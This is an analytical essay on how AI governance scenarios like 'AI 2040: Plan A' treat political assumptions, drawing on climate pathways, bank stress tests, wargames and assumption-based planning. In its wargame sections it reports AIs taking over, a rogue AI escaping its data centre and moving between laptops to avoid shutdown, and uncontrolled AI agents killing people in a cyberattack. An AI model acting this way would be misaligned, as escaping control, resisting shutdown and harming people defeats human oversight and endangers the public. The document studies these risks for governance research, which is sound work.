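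Under his rule, the payments abroad are a prediction about what the United States would do. Under Alexander's rule, America makes only good choices, yet the authors don't consider these payments fair. The two rules conflict, and readers can't learn from either what the authors would prefer. A reader who objects that $9,000 is unjust won't know that the authors agree.

Someone who objects that $9,000 is too generous to be realistic has a real disagreement with the proposal. With roughly 270 million American adults and 8 billion people elsewhere, about a fifth of the money would go abroad if American fees paid for all of it. The United States has usually spent about 1 per cent of its federal budget on foreign aid, so the proposal's concession to political reality may not go far enough.

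The rule also makes it hard to tell which recommendations are concessions. Kokotajlo said the team didn't want to recommend "Listen to us and do everything we say forever", because that isn't politically possible. The team first looked for steps that politicians might seriously consider, then chose the best of those rather than the most likely. A recommendation in Plan A can therefore be something the team wants, or only the best version it thought it could ask for.

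### Four labels

A scenario writer could remove most of this confusion by marking each important claim with one of four labels, so that critics know which kind of objection matters for that claim.

| Label | Meaning | Useful objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended | The authors want someone to do this | It would do harm, or another step would do more good |
| Predicted | The authors expect this if others follow their recommendations | Those people would act differently |
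| Conceded | The authors would prefer something else but think it infeasible | The preferred version is feasible, or even this one isn't |
| Stipulated | The authors take this as given | The plan fails without it |

Two conditions would keep authors from choosing whichever label is most convenient. First, they should call an action recommended only when it is for the people they are advising to take, because otherwise they could protect a weak prediction by calling it advice. Plan A advises American policymakers, so nothing Beijing does can count as recommended. Second, whenever authors concede something, they should name the version they would have preferred.

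Many events need more than one label, as five from Plan A show.

| Event | Labels |
| --- | --- |
| The US president offers China a deal (2029) | The offer: recommended. A president who chooses to make it: stipulated |
| China accepts (2029) | Predicted |
| Training restarts (January 2030) | The restart under joint rules: recommended. Quick confidence that thieves can't steal the models: stipulated |
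| People outside the United States receive $9,000 each (2035) | Some payment abroad: recommended. The amount: conceded, with equal payments preferred |
| AIs gain final control over nuclear weapons (2040) | The handover, once people are sure the AIs are aligned: recommended. The pace: conceded, with a slower one preferred if the deal could last |

China's acceptance of the deal seems to be a prediction, though Friedman would probably call it a stipulation. In the storylines for Plans B and C, the United States refuses inspections and China rejects the deal, so China's answer depends on the terms, as it should in a prediction. The president's choice, however, changes only because each storyline has a different president. The prediction about China may still be a poor one. Larsen admits that the team knows much more about AI than about politics, and he asks others to study how the Chinese Communist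 Party would see such a deal.

A stipulation should come with a note on how much depends on it, as the restart of training shows. Larsen says the date of the restart doesn't matter much, since the two countries could stay paused until they were confident that nobody could steal the models. It matters more that they can eventually agree on whether theft is possible. If they never agreed, the pause might not end, and Plan A would become something closer to Plan S.

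The label on the handover answers part of Ngo's question. Alexander says the plan has to achieve its aims within a decade or two because, besides the danger from hidden projects, the deal may collapse and better chips will make cheating easier. Kokotajlo says that if the team became convinced such deals could last for decades, this would be a strong argument for something much more like Plan S. The hurry is therefore largely a concession to the weakness of the agreement. This is one of the most important facts about the plan, but readers have to piece it together from a blog post and an interview.

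Some scenario writers already do part of this. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) includes a section on assumptions in each of its scenarios, and the AI Futures Project has its supplement. But a reader who comes across China's acceptance mid-story is unlikely to look it up elsewhere. AI 2040 already has at least 99 footnotes, so it could also carry a one-word label beside each major event. These labels would also let the authors keep the dates that Ngo wanted to remove, which their economic model depends on, while showing readers which dates they recommend.

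## How do climate scenarios and bank stress tests handle political assumptions?

Labels show readers which political changes a scenario takes for granted. Readers also need to know whether those changes fit the rest of the scenario, and how the policy would fare if politics turned out worse than assumed. Climate researchers and bank supervisors have years of practice with both problems. Future warming depends partly on what governments agree to do, so climate researchers have had to build politics into their scenarios. Bank supervisors have to decide how bad a crisis banks should be able to survive, and banks would usually prefer to be tested against a mild one.

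### Separating the world from the policy

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five accounts of how the world might develop over this century. They cover population, economic growth, technology and relations between countries, but leave out climate policy. In SSP1, countries cooperate and growth becomes sustainable. In SSP2, historical patterns continue. SSP3 is a world of regional rivalry, with fast population growth and slow technological progress. In SSP4, inequality grows within and between countries. In SSP5, fossil fuels power rapid growth.

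The pathways contain no climate policy, so researchers can run one with and without a policy and compare the results. But to model a global carbon tax, they have to assume which countries adopt it and when. Two models can give very different costs for the same target just because one assumes a worldwide carbon market and the other assumes different national rules. In *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014) proposed that researchers record these choices separately as a set of "shared climate policy assumptions".

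Each package sets out goals, such as emissions targets, and instruments, such as taxes, subsidies or a trading scheme. It also lists obstacles. For example, a group of countries might stay out of any agreement until a given date, or governments might be unable to enforce a carbon price on some land. Someone designing a good outcome would be tempted to leave the obstacles out.

Kriegler and colleagues assign a policy to the policy package or to the world by asking whether governments would adopt it, at the same strength, if they had no climate goals. A country might require some renewable electricity for energy security, and that rule would be part of the world. A stricter version meant to cut emissions would go in the package. By the same test, American export controls on AI chips mostly belong to the world, since Washington would probably want them for military reasons even if nobody feared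 losing control of AI. The inspections in AI 2040: Plan A belong to the package.

The package also has to fit the world it is put into. Kriegler and colleagues point out that countries split into rival blocs are unlikely to share a single carbon market. The one exception they allow is that researchers may put an "idealized policy" into a world that doesn't suit it, to learn how the policy itself works, as long as they compare it with a more realistic policy.

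A sceptic could say that Plan A is an idealised policy. Its two main powers distrust each other enough to build data centres within reach of each other's armies, yet they publish most of their AI research. A defender could reply that rivals are exactly the countries that need arms control, and that the INF Treaty was agreed in a very fragmented world. That is a good defence of narrow limits with inspections, but a weaker one of a deal that covers most of a new industry.

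Researchers have since adapted the idea to single countries. *Shared Policy Assumptions (SPAs)*, from the Swiss federal research institute WSL, describes four policy packages that differ in how ambitious climate policy is and how far the state intervenes, plus a baseline with 2024 policies. The "Green State" and the "Ecological Republic" both have ambitious targets, but the second relies more on voluntary measures by citizens and businesses. Comparing the two shows whether a result depends on the target or on how a government pursues it.

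### Which worlds can reach 1.5°C?

*Scenarios towards limiting global-mean temperature increase below 1.5°C* (Rogelj, Popp and colleagues, 2018) tested a demanding target in all five worlds. Six teams, each with its own computer model of energy, land use and the economy, tried to limit the extra heat that human activity traps to 1.9 watts per square metre in 2100. That gives about a two-thirds chance that warming will be below 1.5°C in that year, although it may go higher first. Each team adjusted a price on greenhouse gases until its model met the target or could find no solution.

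*The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) set policy assumptions for each pathway, which the teams used. The table shows the assumptions about cooperation beside the results.

| Pathway | When regions join global climate action | Models that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSP1, sustainability | From 2020 | 6 of 6 |
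| SSP2, middle of the road | Between 2020 and 2040 | 4 of 6 |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Richer regions 2020–2040, poorer regions 2030–2050 | 0 of 1 |
| SSP4, inequality | From 2020 | 1 of 3 |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled growth | Between 2020 and 2040 | 2 of 4 |

Only one team tried to meet the target in SSP3, because three others had already failed there with an easier target, roughly equivalent to 2°C. Rogelj and colleagues attribute the failure to several causes combined. A large population needs more food and energy, rivalry slows the spread of technology, governments protect few forests, and countries prefer fossil fuels. Climate policy also stays fragmented until 2050, by which time it is too late.

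The teams assumed much of the result that rivalry makes the target impossible. Riahi and colleagues chose each policy package mainly to reinforce the difficulties already in its pathway. SSP3 therefore combines the worst conditions with the slowest cooperation, and the experiment can't show how much of the failure is due to politics. SSP4 is more informative because countries there cooperate from 2020, as they do in SSP1. Two of the three models still failed to reach the target, in at least one case because governments could not control tropical deforestation. So early cooperation isn't enough if some governments can't carry out what they agreed.

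The assumptions in the cooperation column are also somewhat optimistic. Even in the world of regional rivalry, every region has joined by 2050. The assumptions don't include a country that joins and then leaves, as the United States has done twice with the Paris climate agreement.

A failed model run doesn't prove that the target is impossible in reality. In SSP2, for example, the lowest level the Dutch model IMAGE could reach was 2.15 watts, with a carbon price rising to about $1,000 a tonne by 2100. A team willing to assume a higher price might have got closer to the target. A successful run doesn't prove feasibility either, since Rogelj and colleagues note that the models assume broad public acceptance and few institutional barriers. They add that progress can also be faster than the models project, as when renewable energy became cheaper than even optimistic scenarios had projected 20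 years earlier.

Some researchers treat the share of models that succeed as a rough indicator of risk. This share is useful for comparing pathways, but success in 4 of 6 models doesn't mean a 67 per cent chance of success, because the six teams were the ones available, not a random sample. Climate researchers also disagree about whether scenarios should be assigned probabilities at all.

Still, publishing the failures was a good decision. An empty cell in the table is a result, and readers can see which assumptions produced it. In the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest, by contrast, someone who couldn't find a path to the required future had nothing to submit.

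### Can researchers measure political feasibility?

Jewell and Cherp, in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, argue that the models behind climate scenarios leave out most of what makes a policy politically difficult. They break the problem into three questions: what exactly has to happen, when and where, and who has to do it. A coal phase-out may cost the world very little in a model, but a minister will care more about the cost to miners in her own district and whether her government can afford to compensate them.

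Their best example is the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to phase out most coal power. More than 50 countries, cities and states joined in 2017, but this is weak evidence of rapid political change because joining required little of most of them. The members mostly had power plants more than 35 years old and got less than a fifth of their electricity from coal. Their pledges covered less than 1 per cent of the emissions that the world's existing coal plants were on course to produce. By contrast, China, with almost half the world's coal power, had plants that were 12 years old on average.

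Jewell and Cherp therefore object to explanations based on political will, which they think confuse what is desirable with what is feasible. They accept that strong motives can make up for weak capacity, but think this is rare. Pakistan, spurred on by India's bomb programme, introduced nuclear power with an economy of $13 billion, while countries have usually needed more than $50 billion. Political constraints are "soft", meaning they make an outcome less likely without ruling it out, and they can loosen as technology gets cheaper or governments become more capable.

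They expected this to take too long to meet the 1.5°C target. In November 2025, the UN Environment Programme reported that the world would very likely pass 1.5°C of warming within a decade. This suggests that the models that assumed early global cooperation left out something important. However, one correct forecast doesn't prove their approach right, and many people who didn't use it expected the same.

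Their approach, applied to Plan A, would focus less on whether leaders are frightened and more on who pays. Germany negotiated its coal exit with the people who opposed it and promised more than €40 billion to the affected communities, while talks on compensating the power companies continued. A scenario in which AI companies publish their most valuable methods needs a similar deal that specifies the amount and who would pay it.

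Brutschin and colleagues (2021), in *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios*, tried to make such judgements more systematic. They score a scenario on 24 indicators, which IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, groups into five dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples of what the researchers check |
| --- | --- |
| Geophysical | Whether enough wind, sunlight and plant material is available |
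| Technological | How fast wind, solar, nuclear power and carbon capture grow |
| Economic | Lost output, carbon prices, coal plants closed early |
| Socio-cultural | Changes in diet and energy use |
| Institutional | Speed of emissions cuts compared with governments' capacity |

Thresholds divide the scores into three levels. A change is of low concern if the literature documents something like it, medium concern if researchers could plausibly extrapolate it from what they know, and high concern if its speed is unprecedented and speculative. Anyone who disagrees with a threshold can replace it and recalculate.

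Brutschin and colleagues found that the institutional dimension, which scenarios often ignore, was one of the main sources of concern. They also found a trade-off over time that a single verdict of "feasible" or "infeasible" would hide. Early action causes more disruption at first, but delay creates larger problems that last longer.

Later work put such limits into the models themselves. Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*, started with the most ambitious scenarios, which had about a 50 per cent chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C. When they added feasibility limits, especially institutional ones, the best chance fell to between 5 and 45 per cent. A later summary of the study gives 10 to 50 per cent. Both ranges are wide, so the result depends heavily on how strict the researchers assume the limits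 are.

Bertram and colleagues represent institutions by government effectiveness, meaning how well governments can put policies into practice. If this measure were applied to AI, Plan A might score quite well, since the United States and China both have capable governments by most standards. But the score wouldn't measure whether either would let the other's inspectors in. A feasibility study for an AI agreement would have to measure whether governments would consent to it separately from whether they could carry it out.

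### Who chooses the crisis?

Bank supervisors care less about where a crisis comes from. In a stress test, they estimate how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession and whether it would have enough capital left to keep lending. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first. In the United States, the Federal Reserve writes the main scenario and runs its own models on the banks' data. A bank that does poorly may have to hold more capital, so a bank that wrote its own scenario would have an incentive to choose a short recession.

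Supervisors usually want a scenario to be "severe but plausible", meaning bad enough to expose weaknesses and believable enough that a bank's directors will act on them. That leaves a lot to judgement, so the Fed limits its own discretion with a rule. Unemployment must rise by 3 to 5 percentage points, as it has in severe American recessions, or by more if needed to reach 10 per cent. This makes the shock larger when unemployment is low, which is when people find a crisis hardest to imagine. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by about 5.5 points to 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent, and commercial property loses almost 40 per cent of its value.

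A rule based on past recessions can miss a different kind of crisis. In the Fed's severe scenario for 2022, short-term interest rates stayed near zero. Instead, rates rose sharply, Silicon Valley Bank's long-term bonds lost value, and the bank collapsed in March 2023. The bank wasn't yet subject to the Fed's test, but that scenario would hardly have exposed the problem.

The supervisor's independence can also be disputed. After banking groups sued for more openness, the Fed proposed in October 2025 to publish its models and invite comments on each year's scenarios before using them. Outsiders could then catch mistakes, but banks could also learn for which assets the test projects small losses. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, objected that the changes would weaken the test.

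The Fed's stress-test scenarios mostly leave politics out. A scenario can specify that house prices fall by 30 per cent without saying why, because a bank's losses are much the same whether the cause was a trade war, a pandemic or a quarrel in Congress. People testing an AI agreement could similarly suppose that American inspectors lose access to Chinese data centres for six months, and see whether the agreement survives, without first settling how it happened. But this works less well for an AI agreement, because the cause would affect the response. Washington would react very differently to an epidemic that closed the sites than to a deliberate expulsion of the inspectors.

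### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank starts with its own failure and works back to events that could cause it. Britain's Financial Services Authority made these tests compulsory for large firms at the end of 2010. A bank must first define failure, which may come well before its capital runs out, since a bank can't operate once lenders and customers stop trusting it. After identifying events that could cause failure, the bank judges how likely they are. If the risk is too high, it has to change its business or prepare a response.

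Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had shown why this was useful. Only about a quarter of its money came from ordinary savers, and it raised most of the rest by borrowing in financial markets and selling packages of mortgages. In September 2007 the markets closed to it and savers queued to withdraw their money, although most of its borrowers were still paying. A conventional test might have asked what would happen if house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying. Someone who started by assuming that Northern Rock couldn't open on Monday would probably have thought of funding quite early.

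A weakness of this method is that the bank chooses the disaster scenario. It can choose one so extreme, such as the collapse of the entire financial system, that no sensible preparation would help, and then file its report without changing anything.

### The European test of July 2011

In July 2011, during a debt crisis, the new European Banking Authority published a stress test of 90 banks. Investors feared that Greece would default on its bonds and that other governments might follow. The test's scenario included a recession and lower prices for the government bonds that banks held for trading. But banks classed most of their government bonds as assets they planned to keep. They had to make some provision for losses on these bonds, although the test did not include a default.

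The reason was largely political. European governments had promised to support Greece and were trying to convince investors that no euro country would default. If an EU authority had published estimates of the effects of a default, it would have seemed to expect one.

Eight banks failed the stress test, and together they needed only €2.5 billion in new capital. Imposing losses on private holders of Greek bonds had been too sensitive to include in the test, but six days after the results, euro-area leaders accepted a plan under which those holders would lose about 21 per cent. By March 2012, the loss had grown to more than half of the bonds' face value.

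Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, had passed easily, with a capital ratio of 10.4 per cent in the bad scenario against a pass mark of 5 per cent. In October, less than three months after the results, Belgium agreed to buy Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion and joined France and Luxembourg in promising to guarantee up to €90 billion of the group's borrowing.

The missing Greek default, which people often blame for Dexia's good result, explains only part of it. Dexia owned a lot of bonds from the weaker euro countries and financed them with short-term loans. When the threat of a default frightened lenders, it could not replace those loans. The published test measured capital and did not cover a run by lenders, so including a Greek default alone might not have been enough for Dexia to fail the test.

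The authority limited the damage by publishing each bank's holdings of government bonds, country by country. Analysts quickly ran the default calculations themselves. An organisation that can't examine a politically awkward condition can still publish the data others need to examine it.

### What can AI scenarios borrow?

The climate researchers' separation of world and policy would be easy to copy. The Centre for Future Generations, which cites the SSPs as an influence, went part of the way. It built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no conditions. One is a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, to restrict the most advanced AI models. Another is an escalating rivalry between the United States and China. This makes the political assumptions easy to find, but the agreement is simply present or absent, like a technical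 breakthrough. A package in the style of Kriegler and colleagues would give more detail. For Plan A, it might begin like this:

| Part | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| World | The United States leads in computing power, the two countries distrust each other, and superintelligence arrives around 2030 if nobody intervenes |
| Goal | Delay superintelligence until people are confident that it is safe |
| Instruments | Inspections, a joint ceiling on capabilities, published research, kill switches |
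| Obstacles | Companies sue, Congress refuses money, China restricts inspectors, a new US president wants to leave |

The last row is much less developed than the third. Filling it in would mean giving each obstacle a date and a strength, then checking whether the instruments still work.

Someone other than the Plan A team should choose those dates and strengths. Nobody has the Fed's legal power over research groups, but the team already paid Ngo to criticise its drafts, and it could let him or Friedman set the conditions for a test. To stop a hostile critic from choosing absurd conditions, the two sides could set a rule in advance, as the Fed does. For example, the critic could use anything that has happened to an arms-control agreement since 1945. That would allow severe but plausible conditions, such as a new president who withdraws, as with the Iran deal, or a suspension of inspections,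 as with New START. It would also allow a secret programme like the Soviet Union's work on biological weapons, which grew after Moscow signed the treaty banning them.

Reverse stress tests would help find conditions that such a list leaves out, since no earlier treaty involved anything like expert-level AI. The team could assume that the Consortium collapses in 2034 and ask several people to independently write the events that led to it. If they all blamed the same weak clause, that clause would be a good one to revise first.

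The numerical measures are much harder to apply to AI governance. Banks have records of millions of loans from several recessions, and climate models draw on physics and decades of energy data. Nobody has data on a world with transformative AI or on an agreement to limit it. If six groups built models of Plan A and four found that it worked, the count would mostly reflect what the groups had assumed about alignment and hidden chips. Testers could still report which conditions would make the plan fail and how severe each would have to be. They would have no data for setting a pass mark like the 5 per cent of July 2011, although such a mark would look more precise.

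## What do role-played exercises show about political assumptions?

A plan's author makes fewer of the decisions when a critic sets the conditions, and fewer still in a tabletop exercise, where other people decide what each government and company does. In this kind of wargame, an organiser describes the situation, the players negotiate and choose their moves, and the organiser rules on the results before the next turn begins.

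A scenario writer can simply decide that China accepts a deal, but in a role-played exercise the player representing China has to accept it while negotiating with another player who wants different terms. The AI Futures Project values its own exercise partly for this reason. Its players follow the incentives of their roles, so the stories they produce are roughly in equilibrium, as scenario scrutiny requires.

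Role-played exercises only partly avoid stipulating political outcomes, because the organisers still choose the opening situation, the roles and the rules. For example, if an exercise begins after two presidents have shaken hands, the players did not make that decision.

### The AI Futures Project's games

Kokotajlo described the group's roughly 100 games to 80,000 Hours in July 2026. About 90 began without a deal, a few months before AI could take over AI research. They were set either in the world of *AI 2027* or in a version of it moved to 2028, 2029 or 2030. The organisers asked players to do what they thought their actor would realistically do. A game usually has six or seven turns and covers about a year.

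In these games, the United States and China usually race each other, and so do the American companies, while the president and the companies struggle over who is in charge. Other countries are slow to realize what is happening. The public gets very angry but rarely achieves much. To beat their rivals, the players let AIs improve themselves and give them more and more responsibility, until the AIs could easily take over. Whether they do depends largely on the person playing the AIs, who decides whether they are aligned. In one game, AIs at several companies warned that they might not be able to align their successors and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster.

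Players do reach agreements in these games, but usually too late, after something like an AI escaping from its data centre. Three or four games ended in something close to Plan A. Governments had shut down most of the world's data centres, and an international consortium was working out how to restart slowly. The United States, China or both were running a secret project on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI was moving between collections of laptops to avoid being shut down. Kokotajlo says the rogue AI was the reason for the agreement. The players ran out of time, so nobody knows whether the consortium would have held together.

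These three or four games are the group's best evidence about adoption, because the players weren't briefed to cooperate. They suggest that players can reach a deal like Plan A on their own, but only rarely and only after the kind of accident the plan is meant to prevent.

The other ten or so games, which began with an informal agreement between the United States and China on something like Plan A, went much better on average. The failures included roughly two games in which a new American administration ended a deal that lacked research transparency. Kokotajlo also recalls a game, apparently from this group, in which the AIs were aligned but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Europe and many Americans tried to stop them, without much success.

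### Why better endings say little about adoption

The games with a handshake give evidence about effectiveness and durability, but not about how likely the handshake is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of games with a handshake end well, and 20 per cent of games without one. If the real chance of a handshake is 5 per cent, the overall chance of a good ending is 22.5 per cent. If it is 50 per cent, the overall chance is 45 per cent. The game results would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which chance of a handshake is right.

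The handshake games do test a later step in adoption, turning an informal understanding into actual terms. Some players dropped research transparency at that step.

Comparing the two groups of games probably overstates even the plan's effectiveness. Players who are told that both leaders want a deal also learn that they are playing leaders who already take the danger seriously and are willing to deal with a rival. Such leaders might have done better than average under any plan, so some of the improvement may come from them and not from the deal.

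Ten games are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If new administrations ended two deals out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent, even if the games were random samples of what would really happen. The games that start without a deal are not independent support for *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo says they usually resemble that scenario "not by coincidence", since the group ran some of them as research for it.

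### Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), a different group of researchers, also found agreements fragile in 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The game is about a race to advanced AI, with two teams playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing the others' choices. The facilitator then works out all the results at once. A predefined "technology tree" determines which advances depend on which others, and the teams also have a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

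International agreements came up repeatedly in the games, but so did challenges to their robustness, and defections were common. US elections were disruptive, and no team delayed deployment. The players had to choose whether to cooperate, so the games give mild reason to hope that rivals might reach some agreement, but also reason to doubt that it would last. They also give some independent support to the worry that a US election could end a deal.

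However, the rules may make agreements harder to reach and keep than in reality, so the same players might have cooperated more under different rules. A team that uses one of its two policy actions on a treaty has only one left for everything else, whereas a real government can negotiate for months while its other departments keep working. Choosing actions in secret also makes it harder to reassure a rival.

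The evidence also comes mainly from the memories of three senior facilitators, who answered structured questions about almost 200 hours of play, according to the journal version, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). These facilitators had also helped to design the game and write the paper. They may well remember a dramatic betrayal better than an agreement that everyone kept. The game's main purpose is to teach people about the risks of advanced AI. That is a good reason to make racing dangerous in the game, but a game designed this way doesn't measure how often governments would race.

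### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises resemble a government meeting more than a contest. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human.) Ten to 16 people spend two hours discussing a crisis, which develops further in a second turn, and then recommend what the American president should do. In many runs, they play the president's senior national-security officials. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios when the first report came out in October 2025. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations.

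In a scenario that RAND ran four times in 2025, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't know who is responsible until a week later in the story, when they learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried it out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players' attitude to China depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both.

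A frightening accident might bring the two governments together, but it could also push them towards war if they misread it in the first week. A scenario that relies on such an accident to produce cooperation therefore has to explain how each government finds out what happened and why it believes the other's account.

A shock may also lead to policies that have little to do with slowing AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. One of the main questions for players was still whether to restrict AI models at all or to focus on the people who might misuse them.

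Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, summarise six runs of a crisis scenario closer to Plan A's subject. China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Their willingness to recommend this is mildly encouraging for Plan A, because RAND's exercises assume that politics is much as it is today unless the scenario says otherwise. But players' recommendations followed from how they ranked the two threats, so a different group of players could have produced a different majority.

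These exercises also can't test whether China would accept an offer that players recommend, because all the players act as advisers to the American president and none represents China.

RAND has used a similar method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members whose government had funded and publicly backed an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a strategic asset. This problem matters for scenarios in which governments "simply tell" companies what to do, although the organisers had built it into the exercise by making the company a national champion. The players also found international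 negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

### How well does role-play predict?

Girven says the goal of RAND's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". But *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which presents an early version of the game Intelligence Rising, says that role-plays have a good forecasting record in fields including business and politics.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher who tested role-play on real conflicts whose outcomes he knew, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between neighbouring countries over river water. He disguised the conflicts so that people would not recognise them. Some participants read a description and chose the decision they expected from a short list. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, made forecasts from the same material. Other participants,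 mostly students, took the roles of the parties and negotiated, and Green treated their decision as their forecast.

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green collected forecasts from 21 game theorists on decisions in six conflicts. The choice of conflicts might have put the game theorists at a disadvantage, so his follow-up, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), added three conflicts of the types they prefer to five of the original six. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

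| Study | Conflicts | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | 6 | 28% | 37% | 64% |
| 2005 | 8 | 32% | 31% | 62% |

In the follow-up, the game theorists and the people using unaided judgement did about as well as someone guessing. A commentary on the first study, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, found that the study's design had some biases but that these favoured game theory. Its author, J. Scott Armstrong, had long promoted role-playing as a forecasting method, so he was not neutral.

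These are impressive results, especially since the students weren't nurses or diplomats. Role-play probably helps because players go through the rounds of action and reaction that someone who only reads about a conflict has to imagine. Still, role-play was wrong nearly four times in ten. The 105 role-play forecasts in the follow-up also covered only eight conflicts, because Green had many groups play each one, and eight conflicts is a small sample for a general claim about the method.

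These conflicts also differ greatly from a US–China deal on AI. Green's parties were already in a dispute, his briefings described it accurately, and they had to make one fairly immediate decision with a few possible answers. The briefing for an AI game is a guess about which country will be ahead in 2029 and what its AIs will be able to do. Green's results are a reason to take seriously what players decide once they are in that situation, but they provide no evidence that it will arise and little evidence about whether a deal would last for eleven years.

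### Players, rules and stakes

People who volunteer for a game about AI catastrophe may worry about it more than a real president would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their players came in clusters and were not a cross-section of decision-makers. RAND invited officials from several departments and the intelligence agencies, but 33 of the 50 participants in the four runs about rogue AI were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. In one run, nine of the 12 were junior analysts.

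Green's results with students suggest that players don't need to resemble the people they portray. But the students probably had no strong views on a disguised pay dispute, while many players in AI games have strong views on how dangerous AI is. In a negotiation over Plan A, what a leader will accept depends largely on how much he or she fears AI, and players may base that fear on their own views.

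The organisers' rulings can affect the outcome as much as the players' choices. When the person playing the AIs declares them misaligned, the resulting takeover is not evidence that real AIs would be misaligned. In some games, a newly elected administration ended the deal, but Kokotajlo doesn't say who decided that it would take office. If the organisers did, then part of the deal's failure came from them, as the handshake had.

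These weaknesses matter much more when someone treats the share of games that ended well as a probability than when a game is used to look for flaws. If even one group of players leaves out transparency and then loses control of AI, it has found a problem that Plan A's designers need to answer, however rare it is.

Finally, players have little to lose. Someone playing the president can admit Chinese inspectors without facing angry senators or losing an election, so players may concede too readily. But someone playing a chief executive can risk everyone's lives without facing the consequences, so players may also race too readily. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Green's role-players had no real stakes either and still did well, so the lack of stakes doesn't rule out using role-play for a short dispute. It is a more serious problem for an agreement that has to last, because no player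 has to defend the deal for years while an opponent campaigns against it.

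## How can an exercise vary the political conditions instead of fixing them?

Players in a wargame can refuse a deal, but organisers only have the resources to try a few opening situations. Planners in other fields have methods that take fewer resources to learn how much a plan depends on politics. They list the plan's assumptions and prepare for each one to fail, or they test the same plan under hundreds of different conditions.

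### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army as the Cold War ended and plans built around a single expected future stopped making sense. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe it mainly as a way to improve an existing plan, not to write a new one. The planner works through five steps:

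1. List the assumptions, meaning everything the plan takes to be true about the future.
2. Pick out the load-bearing assumptions, whose failure would force a change of plan, and keep those that a plausible event could break within the period the plan covers.
3. For each of these, choose a signpost, an event or threshold that would show the assumption is failing.
4. Find shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
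5. Find hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the steps with a dinner date. The plan always depends on the guest being free on Friday, but that is much less certain for a first date than for a spouse's birthday. If the car has been unreliable, taking it to a garage is a shaping action, and joining a motoring club is a hedge.

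Planners may leave the assumptions that matter unstated. Dewar and his colleagues found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future fighting doctrine, only 15 of which the drafters had stated. Of the examples Dewar and his colleagues print, arguably only the unstated ones were critical to the doctrine. For instance, the drafters had assumed without saying so that American long-range weapons would be effective, and the doctrine would have been in serious trouble if they weren't. To find such assumptions, Dewar and his colleagues suggest looking at each choice in a plan and asking what the world would have to be like for it to be right.

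Planners may leave an assumption off the list for political reasons. Their superiors may order them to assume that NATO will still exist in 20 years. They may also avoid mentioning an assumption because it is awkward, as when Army planners took for granted that there would still be a separate Army. A Greek default, which the European bank test of 2011 left out, was awkward in the same way. Dewar and his colleagues recommend reviewing such assumptions now and then, in private if necessary.

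Applied to AI 2040: Plan A, the steps might produce a table like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The president who takes office in 2029 wants a deal | Neither main candidate has backed one by mid-2028 | Brief both campaigns | Draft domestic rules that need no treaty |
| Chinese leaders prefer a deal to racing | Beijing refuses even a joint trial of inspection equipment | Work with Chinese scientists on verification | Prepare smaller agreements, such as incident reporting |
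| Congress gives the president power over AI companies | No law on advanced AI by the end of 2028 | Help to draft a bill | Negotiate contracts under which companies admit inspectors |
| Inspectors can detect new training | A refitted data centre hides a test run from them | Pay for better equipment | Train people to check by hand that chips are off |

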